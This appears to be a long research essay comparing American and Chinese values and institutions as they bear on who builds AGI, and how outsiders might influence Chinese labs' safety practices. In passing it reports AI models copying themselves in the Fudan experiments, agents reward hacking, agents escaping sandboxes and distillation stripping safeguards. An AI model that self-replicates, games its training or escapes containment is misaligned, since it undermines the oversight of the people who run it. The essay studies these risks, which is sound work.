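Religion explains more of the gap. About a third of American donations in 2014, roughly $115 billion, went to religious organisations. In China only about 2 percent of adults are Christian, according to research by Conrad Hackett and Yunping Tong summarised in *God Trends* (Lewis, 2025). Even if individuals gave all $115 billion, their other donations still came to 0.8 percent of American GDP, more than 25 times the Chinese share.

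Both countries let people deduct donations from their taxable income. This makes little difference to most Chinese workers, who earn too little to pay income tax. Most American taxpayers don't claim the deduction either, since a 2017 law made it worthwhile for far fewer of them. The Charities Aid Foundation found no link between overall tax levels and giving, but didn't test whether tax relief affects donations.

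The Chinese state has also made it hard to found a charity. Until the Charity Law of 2016, most charities needed a government agency as a sponsor to register, and only a few organisations, mostly with official links, could raise money from the public. Donations to one of these, the Red Cross Society of China, fell sharply after 2011, when a young woman who claimed a connection to it showed off her luxury cars online. The 2016 law made registration easier, but charities still need permission to raise money from the public.

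People in China gave more as the options for giving improved. UCLA reports that the number of private foundations there grew more than elevenfold between 2006 and 2016. The gap in giving therefore probably reflects limits on organising as well as how much people want to help.

Charity statistics leave out some Chinese generosity. Adult children have a legal duty to support their elderly parents, and migrant workers send large sums home. Strangers also help each other online. By the end of 2023, users of the fundraising site Waterdrop had given more than 60 billion yuan towards the medical bills of about three million patients. Chinese law treats these appeals as personal requests for help, not as charity. They raise an average of about 8 billion yuan a year, not far below the 11.6 billion yuan that the foundation counted for 2013.

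Supporting relatives is weak evidence of concern for outsiders, which people worry an AGI in charge of everyone might lack. The gifts to sick strangers are better evidence. Counting all of this giving would narrow the gap but might not close it, because Americans also support relatives and give to medical appeals.

### Lost wallets

A field experiment can avoid these accounting problems by putting everyone in the same situation. In *Civic honesty around the globe*, Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues (2019) had assistants hand in more than 17,000 supposedly lost wallets at the front desks of hotels, police stations, courts and other institutions in 40 countries. The wallets were transparent and held business cards with the owner's email address, and some also held money. The researchers recorded whether the person at the desk emailed the owner.

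According to Scientific American, only 14 percent of people in China reported the wallet, the lowest rate of any country, and 76 percent did in Switzerland, the highest. The United States came near the middle. In 38 of the 40 countries, people were more likely to report a wallet that had more money in it.

Chinese critics objected to the use of email. One, named Wu, told the South China Morning Post that most Chinese people don't use email for daily communication and that a busy receptionist might have put the wallet aside. In *Randomized studies in China show...*, Hung, Yiu and colleagues (2025) found that Chinese participants were much more likely to put a WeChat contact than an email address on their own belongings. They report that 59.3 percent of people got in touch through WeChat and 7 percent by email, though the two figures aren't directly comparable.

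Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling Controversies over Civic Honesty Measurement*, repeated the experiment in China, but after waiting for an email, their assistants also went back to try to recover the wallet. Heretical Insights, in *China Derangement Syndrome*, gives the email rates as 22.2 percent for wallets without money and 32.7 percent for wallets with money. But the team recovered about 78 percent of the 496 wallets, so at least half of all the wallets were still safe even though nobody had emailed the owner.

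Yang and colleagues suggested that people in collectivist cultures, which put the group before the individual, look after a lost wallet until the owner returns for it. They supported this by showing that recovery rates were higher in provinces with more rice paddies, a common proxy for collectivism because growing rice requires neighbours to cooperate.

Tannenbaum, Marechal and Cohn, in *Additional Details for "A Closer Look at Civic Honesty in Collectivist Cultures"*, found an error in that analysis. The regression already included a separate adjustment for each city, and each city had only one rice figure, so the regression could not estimate a separate effect of rice. The apparent effect was strongly positive when the software used Beijing as its baseline and strongly negative when it used Shanghai. Tannenbaum and colleagues then ran 4,400 corrected versions of the analysis and found no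 significant effect of collectivism in any of them.

They also defend using emails as a measure of honesty. Among returned wallets that had contained money, some of the money was missing from 13 percent of those nobody had emailed about, compared with 5 percent of those somebody had. The number of wallets was small, so this difference could be due to chance.

These criticisms don't undermine the recovery rate, which shows that most of the Chinese receptionists who didn't email were not thieves. The 14 percent figure therefore badly understates the Chinese receptionists' honesty. But keeping a wallet safe doesn't help an owner who doesn't know where it is, and nobody has measured recovery in the same way in the United States. We therefore can't tell from these experiments which country's receptionists are more honest.

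### Who wants to create hell

The reader who slightly preferred a Chinese future was partly worried about Western belief in eternal punishment. Christianity Daily's *62% of Americans Believe Jesus Will Return; 57% Believe Hell Is Real* reports that nearly 57 percent of American adults say hell is a literal place of eternal punishment. But believing that God punishes people forever is different from wanting humans to do it.

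In *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, Althaus, Harris and colleagues surveyed 3,082 adults in six countries about the second idea. They counted a person as a consistent supporter only if that person agreed with a statement such as "If hell didn't exist, or if it stopped existing, we should create it", chose "Forever" when asked how long the most evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and said that at least 1 percent of humanity deserves this.

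| Statement | US, UK and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| We should create hell if it doesn't exist | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| We should have a system that causes deserving people unbearable pain forever | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system if I could | 7–11% | 16–23% |

One of the researchers put the figures at about 16 to 19 percent for China and 10 to 14 percent for the United States. He pointed out that this would count against a Chinese future, although most Chinese people are atheists or agnostics.

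The percentages come from 1,084 of the participants. The researchers excluded people who failed either of two attention checks, admitted to answering dishonestly or gave an impossible age. They also excluded people whose estimates of how much of humanity deserved a very happy life and how much deserved eternal pain added up to well over 100 percent.

These exclusions greatly affect the results. A reader noticed that in a table of 2,980 mostly unfiltered responses, a quarter of the Chinese participants seemed to think at least 58 percent of humanity deserved eternal pain. The researchers told him to ignore that table and said the figure fell from 58 to 10 percent once they removed the careless answers. He replied that if Chinese participants had been so much less careful, the ones who remained were probably less careful too.

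Random clicking can't explain the result, though. Someone answering at random would agree with the statement about three times in seven, pick "Forever" one time in eleven, and almost always choose at least 1 percent on the slider, so they would count as a consistent supporter only about 4 percent of the time. Other habits might still have inflated the Chinese figure, such as agreeing with survey statements regardless of their content or choosing the most extreme option to show strong disapproval of evil.

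A bigger problem is that the researchers recruited Americans and Britons through one website, Prolific, and everyone else through another, Positly. About 39 percent of the Americans on Prolific were atheists or agnostics, compared with 14 percent of a sample of Americans on Positly. *Hell to Pay*, a study of a national sample of Americans, found that people who believe in Satan and hell tend to be more punitive. The survey may therefore understate American support for eternal punishment.

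The difference could also be due to chance. If 200 of the 1,084 people came from each country, random sampling could easily produce a gap of five or six points. The safest conclusion is that a disturbing minority in both countries gives these answers. The survey is weak evidence that this minority is larger in China, and slightly stronger evidence that it is not much smaller there.

The punishments the two countries impose don't clearly show which is more punitive either. Amnesty International estimates that China executes thousands of people a year, while the United States executed 25 in 2024. But the United States imprisons more than 500 of every 100,000 people. China's official figure is about 120, though it leaves out people awaiting trial and those in camps. These numbers reflect crime rates and officials' decisions as well as public attitudes.

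### Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore

Chinese culture seems unlikely to explain the low level of giving, since we would then expect similar levels in other places that share much of that culture. In Singapore, where about three-quarters of citizens are ethnically Chinese, people gave 0.39 percent of GDP in the 2016 comparison, 13 times the mainland's share. In the Charities Aid Foundation's newer survey, a larger share of donations goes to charities in Hong Kong than anywhere else. Taiwan is home to Tzu Chi, a Buddhist charity with millions of supporters that sends disaster relief around the world.

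These cases refute the idea that people with a Chinese cultural background won't give to organised charity, but they don't prove that the Communist Party is responsible for the gap. Singapore has had one ruling party since 1959 and has never been a liberal democracy. Japan and South Korea are both democracies with a long Confucian tradition, yet South Koreans gave 0.50 percent of GDP and the Japanese only 0.12 percent. The foundation also used a household survey for Singapore and official statistics for China, which could account for some of the difference between them.

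The utilitarian relies on Taiwan to show that the political system matters more than the culture. Taiwan is a good test in some ways, because it was a dictatorship under martial law until 1987 and then became a democracy with a lively civil society. In 2019 it became the first country in Asia to legalise same-sex marriage. But it is also much richer per person than the mainland, spent 50 years under Japanese rule and has depended on American protection. Any of these might have influenced its values.

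Attitudes to punishment have changed less. About four in five Taiwanese people oppose abolishing the death penalty, and the government carried out an execution in January 2025. Hong Kong, which has never been a full democracy, abolished capital punishment in 1993 under British rule. So democracy doesn't reliably make people or their laws less punitive.

Hong Kong might eventually provide better evidence than Singapore or Taiwan. Beijing imposed a national security law there in 2020, and dozens of civil society groups closed over the next few years. The city's culture and wealth changed much less. If giving to independent causes falls in Hong Kong while similar giving holds steady in Singapore and Taiwan, that would suggest the political system affects giving. Even then, the evidence would come from one city of 7.5 million people, many of whom left after the law took effect.

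### From a population to an AGI

Even if Americans are more generous and less vengeful than Chinese people, this difference could affect an AGI only through the text it learned from, the people who trained it, the rulers who commanded it, or a later public decision about its use.

Training text is the most direct way for national values to reach a model, but it connects a model to a language more than to a country. About 45 percent of the pages in Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers use, are in English and about 5 percent are in Chinese. Developers in both countries train on text in both languages, and Chinese developers also train on the outputs of American models. The people who write most internet text aren't a representative sample of any population, and later training can override what a model learned from them. Chinese and American models didn't differ consistently in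 how they treated animals, which suggests that training text doesn't pass on national values very reliably.

Developers have more influence because they choose how a model should behave. But a few hundred well-paid engineers in Hangzhou and San Francisco may have more in common with each other than with farmers in their own countries. Many in both places also grew up in China. The research group MacroPolo found that 38 percent of leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had taken their first degree in China, slightly more than had taken it in the United States. If a Chinese upbringing made someone more likely to build a cruel AGI, American companies would have the problem too. In both countries, managers can overrule the engineers, and Chinese managers also have to satisfy the regulator.

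Rulers could have the most influence, but Chinese citizens, unlike Americans, don't elect theirs. A poll of Chinese citizens is therefore poor evidence of what Xi Jinping would do, and his record in office is a much better guide.

The number of people who share command may matter more than the population they come from. Suppose that 17 percent of Chinese people and 12 percent of Americans would create a hell if they could. Those would also be the chances that a single commander picked at random from each population would want to create one. If nine randomly picked commanders decided by majority vote, the chance of a majority in favor would fall to about 1 percent in China and 0.2 percent in the United States.

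Leaders aren't a random sample of the population. In the survey, people who wanted to create hell scored somewhat higher on sadism and on several signs of fanaticism, and history suggests that such people are unusually willing to seize power. Althaus worries in *David Althaus's Shortform* that fanatics might use AGI to make the world fit their beliefs instead of changing their minds. Expressing a cruel wish in a survey takes little effort, and Althaus, Harris and colleagues point out that a powerful AI might make carrying it out almost as easy.

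The public might also get a say in how a controllable AGI is used once it has been built. Americans could vote on this if their elections still worked, while Chinese citizens would have a say only if the party consulted them. Some people hope that humanity as a whole would reflect on its values before making any permanent decisions, perhaps with an equal say for everyone alive. If everyone had an equal say, Chinese citizens would have about 17 percent of the influence and Americans about 4 percent, whichever country built the AGI.

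## Whether outsiders can influence Chinese labs

Much of the world's alignment research happens in the San Francisco Bay Area and London. If Chinese developers use its findings, a Chinese AGI will be safer, and it will matter less which country leads.

Suppose someone thinks a controlled Chinese AGI would be worth 0.9 times as much as an American one. She puts the chance of losing control at 20 percent for a Chinese project and 10 percent for an American one. By the earlier formula, she could accept 3.6 extra percentage points of risk to raise the chance of an American lead from 70 to 90 percent. If shared research cut the Chinese risk to 10 percent, she could accept only half as much.

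Better alignment would also make an AI obey its owners more reliably, whoever they are. In the opening example, the Chinese project had a 10 percent chance of losing control and a 30 percent chance of tyranny if control held. Lowering the chance of losing control to 5 percent would raise the overall chance of tyranny from 27 to 28.5 percent but reduce the total chance of disaster from 37 to 33.5 percent.

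Outsiders can also help a lab that is behind more easily than one that is ahead. While American labs lead, they meet most new dangers first and can publish effective safeguards before Chinese models become as capable. A leading Chinese lab would face problems that nobody abroad had yet seen in a system that capable.

### Research that improves the product

Chinese developers already use several methods that began as safety research. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted a way to give an AI goals that are hard to write down. They repeatedly showed people two short clips of a simulated robot and asked which looked more like a backflip. After about 900 answers, the robot could do a backflip. Chinese and American companies now use this method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, to make their chatbots helpful.

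DeepSeek borrowed constitutional AI from Anthropic, a method in which an AI judges answers against written principles, replacing many of the human raters. According to its technical report on V3, DeepSeek had the model vote on its own answers and trained it on the results. The company reported that this improved V3's performance on open-ended questions.

Both methods make a chatbot more pleasant to use, so a company has a commercial reason to adopt them. Testing whether a model hides its abilities uses computing power and might delay a launch. Chinese companies that have taken up this kind of work because of foreign research are much harder to find.

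Chinese researchers follow foreign work. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, host Nathan Labenz describes a two-week trip in July 2026 and lists Chinese papers that closely resemble Western ones, on subjects such as deception and models that detect when they are being tested. He also heard that a big Chinese technology company has an AI agent read the American debate about AI safety every day and write a report on it. He presents this as a sign of Chinese interest, but he doesn't name the company, so readers can't check the story, and Anthropic sponsors the podcast. He also admits that Chinese safeguards are weaker than the best American ones.

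At an event in Shanghai, Labenz saw a proposal that could make open-weight models safer. Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which contain many smaller networks and use only a few for each word. The researchers wanted to concentrate dangerous knowledge in particular experts, which a developer could then switch off or remove. AE Studio, an American company, had developed a similar idea with Anthropic. Labenz thinks the Chinese team arrived at the idea independently. If so, the similarity is a sign of shared interests more than of outside influence.

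Peer reviewers have influenced what a leading Chinese company published. When DeepSeek submitted its paper on R1 to *Nature*, the reviewers asked for more information about safety, and the version published in September 2025 included it. But R1 had been available for download since January, so the review did not affect its release.

The British and American tests of Kimi K3 didn't stop Moonshot from publishing the weights. The company later limited how much Kimi would help with hacking, but by then Chinese regulators had become more worried about AI and hacking, so the foreign tests may not have been the reason.

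### Scientists who meet

The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought senior Chinese and Western scientists together since October 2023. At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, they agreed on several red lines, including that no AI should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao.

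The idea of a red line soon appeared in Chinese research. In December 2024, a team at Fudan University reported that two open-weight models had crossed "the self-replicating red line". The team gave each model tools to operate a computer and told it to make a working copy of itself. Meta's Llama succeeded in five of ten trials and Alibaba's Qwen in nine of ten. Beijing's draft export controls also cover AI that is very good at copying itself.

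The scientists' statement may have contributed to this, although the accidents of July 2026 would have drawn officials' attention to the problem anyway. There is still no sign that Alibaba held back a later Qwen model because of the Fudan result.

Singapore hosted a larger exchange in April 2025, where more than 100 researchers from 11 countries agreed on a research agenda called the Singapore Consensus. It covered assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them after release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) adds a fourth area, preparing society for the harm that developers fail to prevent. A companion report recommends ten principles for AI agents, including giving an agent only the access its task requires and making sure people can interrupt it.

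Some contributors work at the Chinese companies Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei, but nobody from DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai contributed. Nobody from the American company xAI did either. The contributors spoke for themselves, not their employers, and the report is, in its own words, "not a policy document". Casper and Mindermann write that existing methods could have prevented many recent accidents, and that better methods won't be enough unless developers have stronger reasons to use them. A company can therefore send a researcher to Singapore and agree with every priority in the report without changing its own practices.

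Companies have broken more specific promises. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Zhipu, now Z.ai, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which required each company to publish a safety framework by February 2025. Z.ai still had not published one in June 2026. Labenz suggests that Chinese companies and officials both see setting standards as the government's job, so a company that published its own might seem to be overstepping.

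### Concordia's position in the middle

Concordia AI has probably done more than any other organisation to connect the two research communities. It explains Chinese policy to foreigners in English, tests models from both countries and organises a safety forum at China's main AI conference. Its head, Brian Tse, sat on the Singapore Consensus steering committee, and one of his colleagues was a lead writer.

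Concordia AI's clearest influence on a developer has been at Shanghai AI Laboratory, which trains the InternLM models. In July 2025, the two organisations wrote a frontier risk framework that uses yellow lines as early warnings and red lines for unacceptable risks. The laboratory then tested a range of recent models and reported that some had crossed yellow lines but none had crossed a red one. An independent group had thus helped a Chinese developer adopt a practice that had spread mostly among American companies. But the laboratory is state-backed and has much less to lose commercially than DeepSeek or Alibaba if a test delays a model.

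Companies have also begun to change, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. In October, it covered a new safety department at ByteDance and DeepSeek's work to reduce reward hacking by its agents. Both are major developers, but they had their own reasons for these changes. An agent that cheats on its training tasks is also a worse product, and Chinese regulators were asking more questions about agents.

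### People who move

Many Chinese AI leaders have worked in the United States. Wu Yonghui left Google for ByteDance in early 2025, and Yao Shunyu went from OpenAI to Tencent later that year. Both were known for making models more capable, and it isn't clear that they took any safety practices with them.

Zhou Bowen is a better example of how people might carry ideas between countries. He worked at IBM in the United States for many years and now directs Shanghai AI Laboratory. In 2024 he proposed that AI capability and safety should rise together along a "45-degree line". A 2025 paper with Zhou as senior author cites a Western plan for proving mathematically that an AI will stay within set limits.

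Yaodong Yang took his doctorate in London and leads alignment research at Peking University. Members of his group co-wrote the 2023 technical report on Baichuan 2, a commercial model, so academic safety researchers have sometimes worked directly with Chinese companies. But companies can use the same methods to train a model to refuse requests for weapons and to avoid politics. In Pan and Xu's test, Baichuan's model refused more questions about Chinese politics than any other model tested.

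A new safety hub at Tsinghua University could make such exchanges more common. Tsinghua's College of AI launched it in July 2026, and speakers at the launch repeatedly named Constellation, in Berkeley, and LISA, in London, as models, according to The Cognitive Revolution. Both are shared workplaces where researchers from different organisations can meet. The hub wants to send students abroad and host foreign researchers, and a European professor on its founding board is moving to Beijing. Slides at the launch credited METR, Apollo Research, Palisade Research, Redwood Research and AISI, which all study dangerous AI.

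The hub is too new to have changed how any developer behaves. But Tsinghua is a good place for it, because several Chinese AI companies recruit there and Z.ai grew out of a Tsinghua lab. A student who learned at the hub to test models for deception could be working at a leading lab a year or two later.

### What a copied model learns

Distillation might make Chinese models safer without anyone intending it. If a Chinese company trains its model on Claude's answers, the model might pick up some of Claude's good behaviour as well as its coding skill.

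American companies say this copying happens on a large scale. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI made similar complaints to Congress about DeepSeek that month.

In an April memo, the White House accused Chinese actors of "industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models, the Los Angeles Times reported. The White House said the copying strips out security protocols but didn't accuse Beijing of approving it. The US Treasury has since imposed sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups over alleged theft of trade secrets.

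China's commerce ministry says the Treasury acted "without any factual basis", according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US 'business risk advisory'*. The ministry also sees American limits on renting computing power abroad as an attempt to suppress Chinese AI. DeepSeek told *Nature*'s reviewers in 2025 that R1 was not trained on reasoning copied from OpenAI's models, although its base model's training data included web pages that contained AI-generated text. Anthropic and OpenAI can see the accounts that used their models, but outsiders can't check who was behind those accounts or how much the copying helped.

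To distil a model, a company chooses questions to ask it, discards unwanted answers and trains its own model on the rest. A company that wants its model to program better will mostly ask about programming, so it will get few refusals and will probably delete those it gets. The small models DeepSeek distilled from R1 picked up hardly any of R1's political censorship, and safety refusals could disappear in the same way.

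Kaiwen Zhou and colleagues found in 2025 that a version of Llama, an American model, was less safe than the original after being trained on the output of R1, a Chinese model. So distillation can weaken the safeguards a model already has, even if nobody set out to remove them.

Alex Cloud and colleagues tested whether a model could pass on a hidden trait. They made a model prefer owls and had it write nothing but lists of numbers. A second model trained on these lists started to prefer owls too. The effect mostly vanished when the two models were built from different base models, as Claude and Chinese models are. A Chinese model trained on Claude's outputs would therefore learn Claude's values only if they appeared in the text itself.

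Safeguards might appear in distillation data when the task is long. A record of Claude fixing a program could show it stopping to ask permission before deleting a file, and a model trained on thousands of such records might learn to do the same. Nobody seems to have tested this with a leading Chinese model. Current evidence suggests that distillation passes on abilities much more reliably than safeguards, so tougher measures against distillation would probably do little harm to safety.

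### The official talks

China's government has far more influence on its developers than any foreign scientist does. Labenz reports that the Cyberspace Administration of China talks to leading companies weekly and sometimes daily. In 2023 the agency kept Chinese chatbots off the market for about six months while officials wrote standards. If American officials convinced Chinese officials that a danger was real, they could therefore change what several labs did at once.

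The first AI talks between the American and Chinese governments failed. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold them in November 2023, and a large American delegation went to Geneva the following May. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side treated runaway AI as an almost theoretical problem and quickly turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the Chinese naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap".

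In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was clearly valuable, but both governments gave up little by making it, because neither wanted to hand its nuclear weapons to a machine, and it placed no requirements on AI developers.

Sullivan urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks, but the administration showed little interest until Anthropic's Mythos alarmed both governments in the spring of 2026. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first session of the new dialogue took place in September as part of trade negotiations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice premier He Lifeng chaired it, according to Taiwan's United Daily News. The trade talks were a practical place to start because senior officials already meet there regularly, but including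 AI in them also makes it easier for either side to give up safety in exchange for concessions on tariffs or chips.

A few days later, Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to set up a channel for AI incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). On 10 November, Bessent said the two countries would share methods of testing models and create a direct alert channel for serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Of these measures, the shared test methods would be the most likely to reach developers, particularly if the CAC then told Chinese companies to use them.

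Trump and Xi met for an hour on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin unless a human is involved. The agreement doesn't appear in any written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Xinhua's account, which Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes, says only that Xi called on both countries to prevent security risks and keep AI "under human control". Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander would have to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole.

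The summit didn't settle the disputes over chips and AI either, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Three days earlier, Washington had tightened its limits on chips and on renting computing power abroad. After the summit, Bessent said American labs needed to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports.

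Officials scheduled the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, and no results seem to have become public by early December. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri proposed in the Chinese outlet Caixin that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That topic would concern the labs' conduct more directly than anything the leaders have announced.

### What an incident channel would have to carry

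Nobody has said publicly what counts as an incident. *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, in The Straits Times, quotes the investor Stephen Wu asking whether a stolen model or a market crash would qualify, and who would staff each end of the line.

Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents. They would then need to agree on when to tell each other, and have technical staff ready to do it. He thinks an AI agent that breaks into computers in the other country would be an obvious case for notification. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel between the governments to be used mainly for serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

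A threshold that high would help prevent a war, because it would let one government explain that an attack was an accident. It would do less for safety at the labs, because it would exclude incidents such as an agent escaping its sandbox without doing damage, which other developers could learn a lot from hearing about.

Each government would also have to answer when the other called. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. An AI accident could happen when relations are just as tense.

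### Why outsiders have so little leverage

Most American safety groups began with money from a few wealthy donors, and Chinese groups can't easily do the same. ChinaTalk found that independent safety work in China has almost no domestic funding. Foreign foundations could pay for some of it, but like all foreign charities they would need an official Chinese sponsor. A Chinese researcher who takes foreign money to argue that Chinese AI is dangerous also risks being seen as a foreign agent. These obstacles are one reason most of the work happens at universities, where a researcher's career depends on the institution.

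American policy strengthens the suspicion that talk about safety is a way to hold China back. People in Washington told Qian that they wanted stricter export controls and measures against distillation so that the United States would have a large enough lead to slow down. A Chinese developer therefore hears calls for caution from people who also want to restrict its access to chips.

Chinese experts at a forum in Hong Kong rejected new calls from Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, for a more cautious pace of AI development, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said that evidence and market conditions should set the pace, not powerful people with their own interests. But he wanted safety standards and compulsory incident reports like those in civil aviation.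 Xue Lan, the moderator, said AI had already begun to improve itself. So the experts accepted much of the argument about danger but rejected a proposal that would have suited their rivals.

Foreign safety advocates could do harm by pushing too hard. If Chinese officials came to associate warnings about losing control of AI with American efforts to contain China, a Chinese scientist who raised the subject might lose influence at home. Scientists who take no position on chip export controls, or who meet in a country such as Singapore, pose less of this risk.

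American companies have themselves cut some links with China. OpenAI blocked access to its models from China in July 2024. In September 2025, Anthropic barred companies majority-owned by Chinese companies from using Claude, wherever they operate. These bans make it harder to steal the models' abilities or use Claude for the Chinese military, but they also make it harder for Chinese safety researchers to study the strongest models. Anthropic researcher Yao Shunyu (not the Yao Shunyu who joined Tencent) left for Google DeepMind and said Anthropic's language about China accounted for about 40 percent of his reasons.

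Chinese labs are short of chips, so safety work takes a larger share of their computing power. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a full set of safety tests takes 0.5 percent of a leading American lab's computing power. The same tests would take 8 percent at a Chinese lab with a sixteenth as much. Chinese labs also have less money to absorb a delay. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, told the Los Angeles Times that OpenAI was worth nearly $800 billion, while leading publicly traded Chinese AI companies were worth about $20 billion each.

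### Influence on American labs

Outside researchers have had more influence on American labs than on Chinese ones, though much less than they wanted. METR, then called ARC Evals, helped develop the idea that a company should say in advance which AI abilities would make it stop, and Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. Other companies followed. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI let METR examine its agents' messages and reasoning, and METR published its findings within about six weeks of the attack. No Chinese developer has publicly given an independent group similar access after an accident.

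American researchers also move easily between independent groups, government institutes and labs. Someone at Constellation may have former colleagues at Anthropic, and a manager there who trusts that person will listen to them even if no rule requires it yet. The Tsinghua hub might create similar connections in China, but that will take years.

Outsiders have had little success when asking American companies to make expensive changes. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every lab for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading lab stopped. When companies did pause some of their work in 2026, they did so because of accidents, not requests from researchers.

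Outsiders' influence is also concentrated on a few companies. Labenz thinks that without OpenAI and Anthropic, much of the reported safety gap between American and Chinese developers would disappear. METR's access to OpenAI would not make an AGI from xAI safer.
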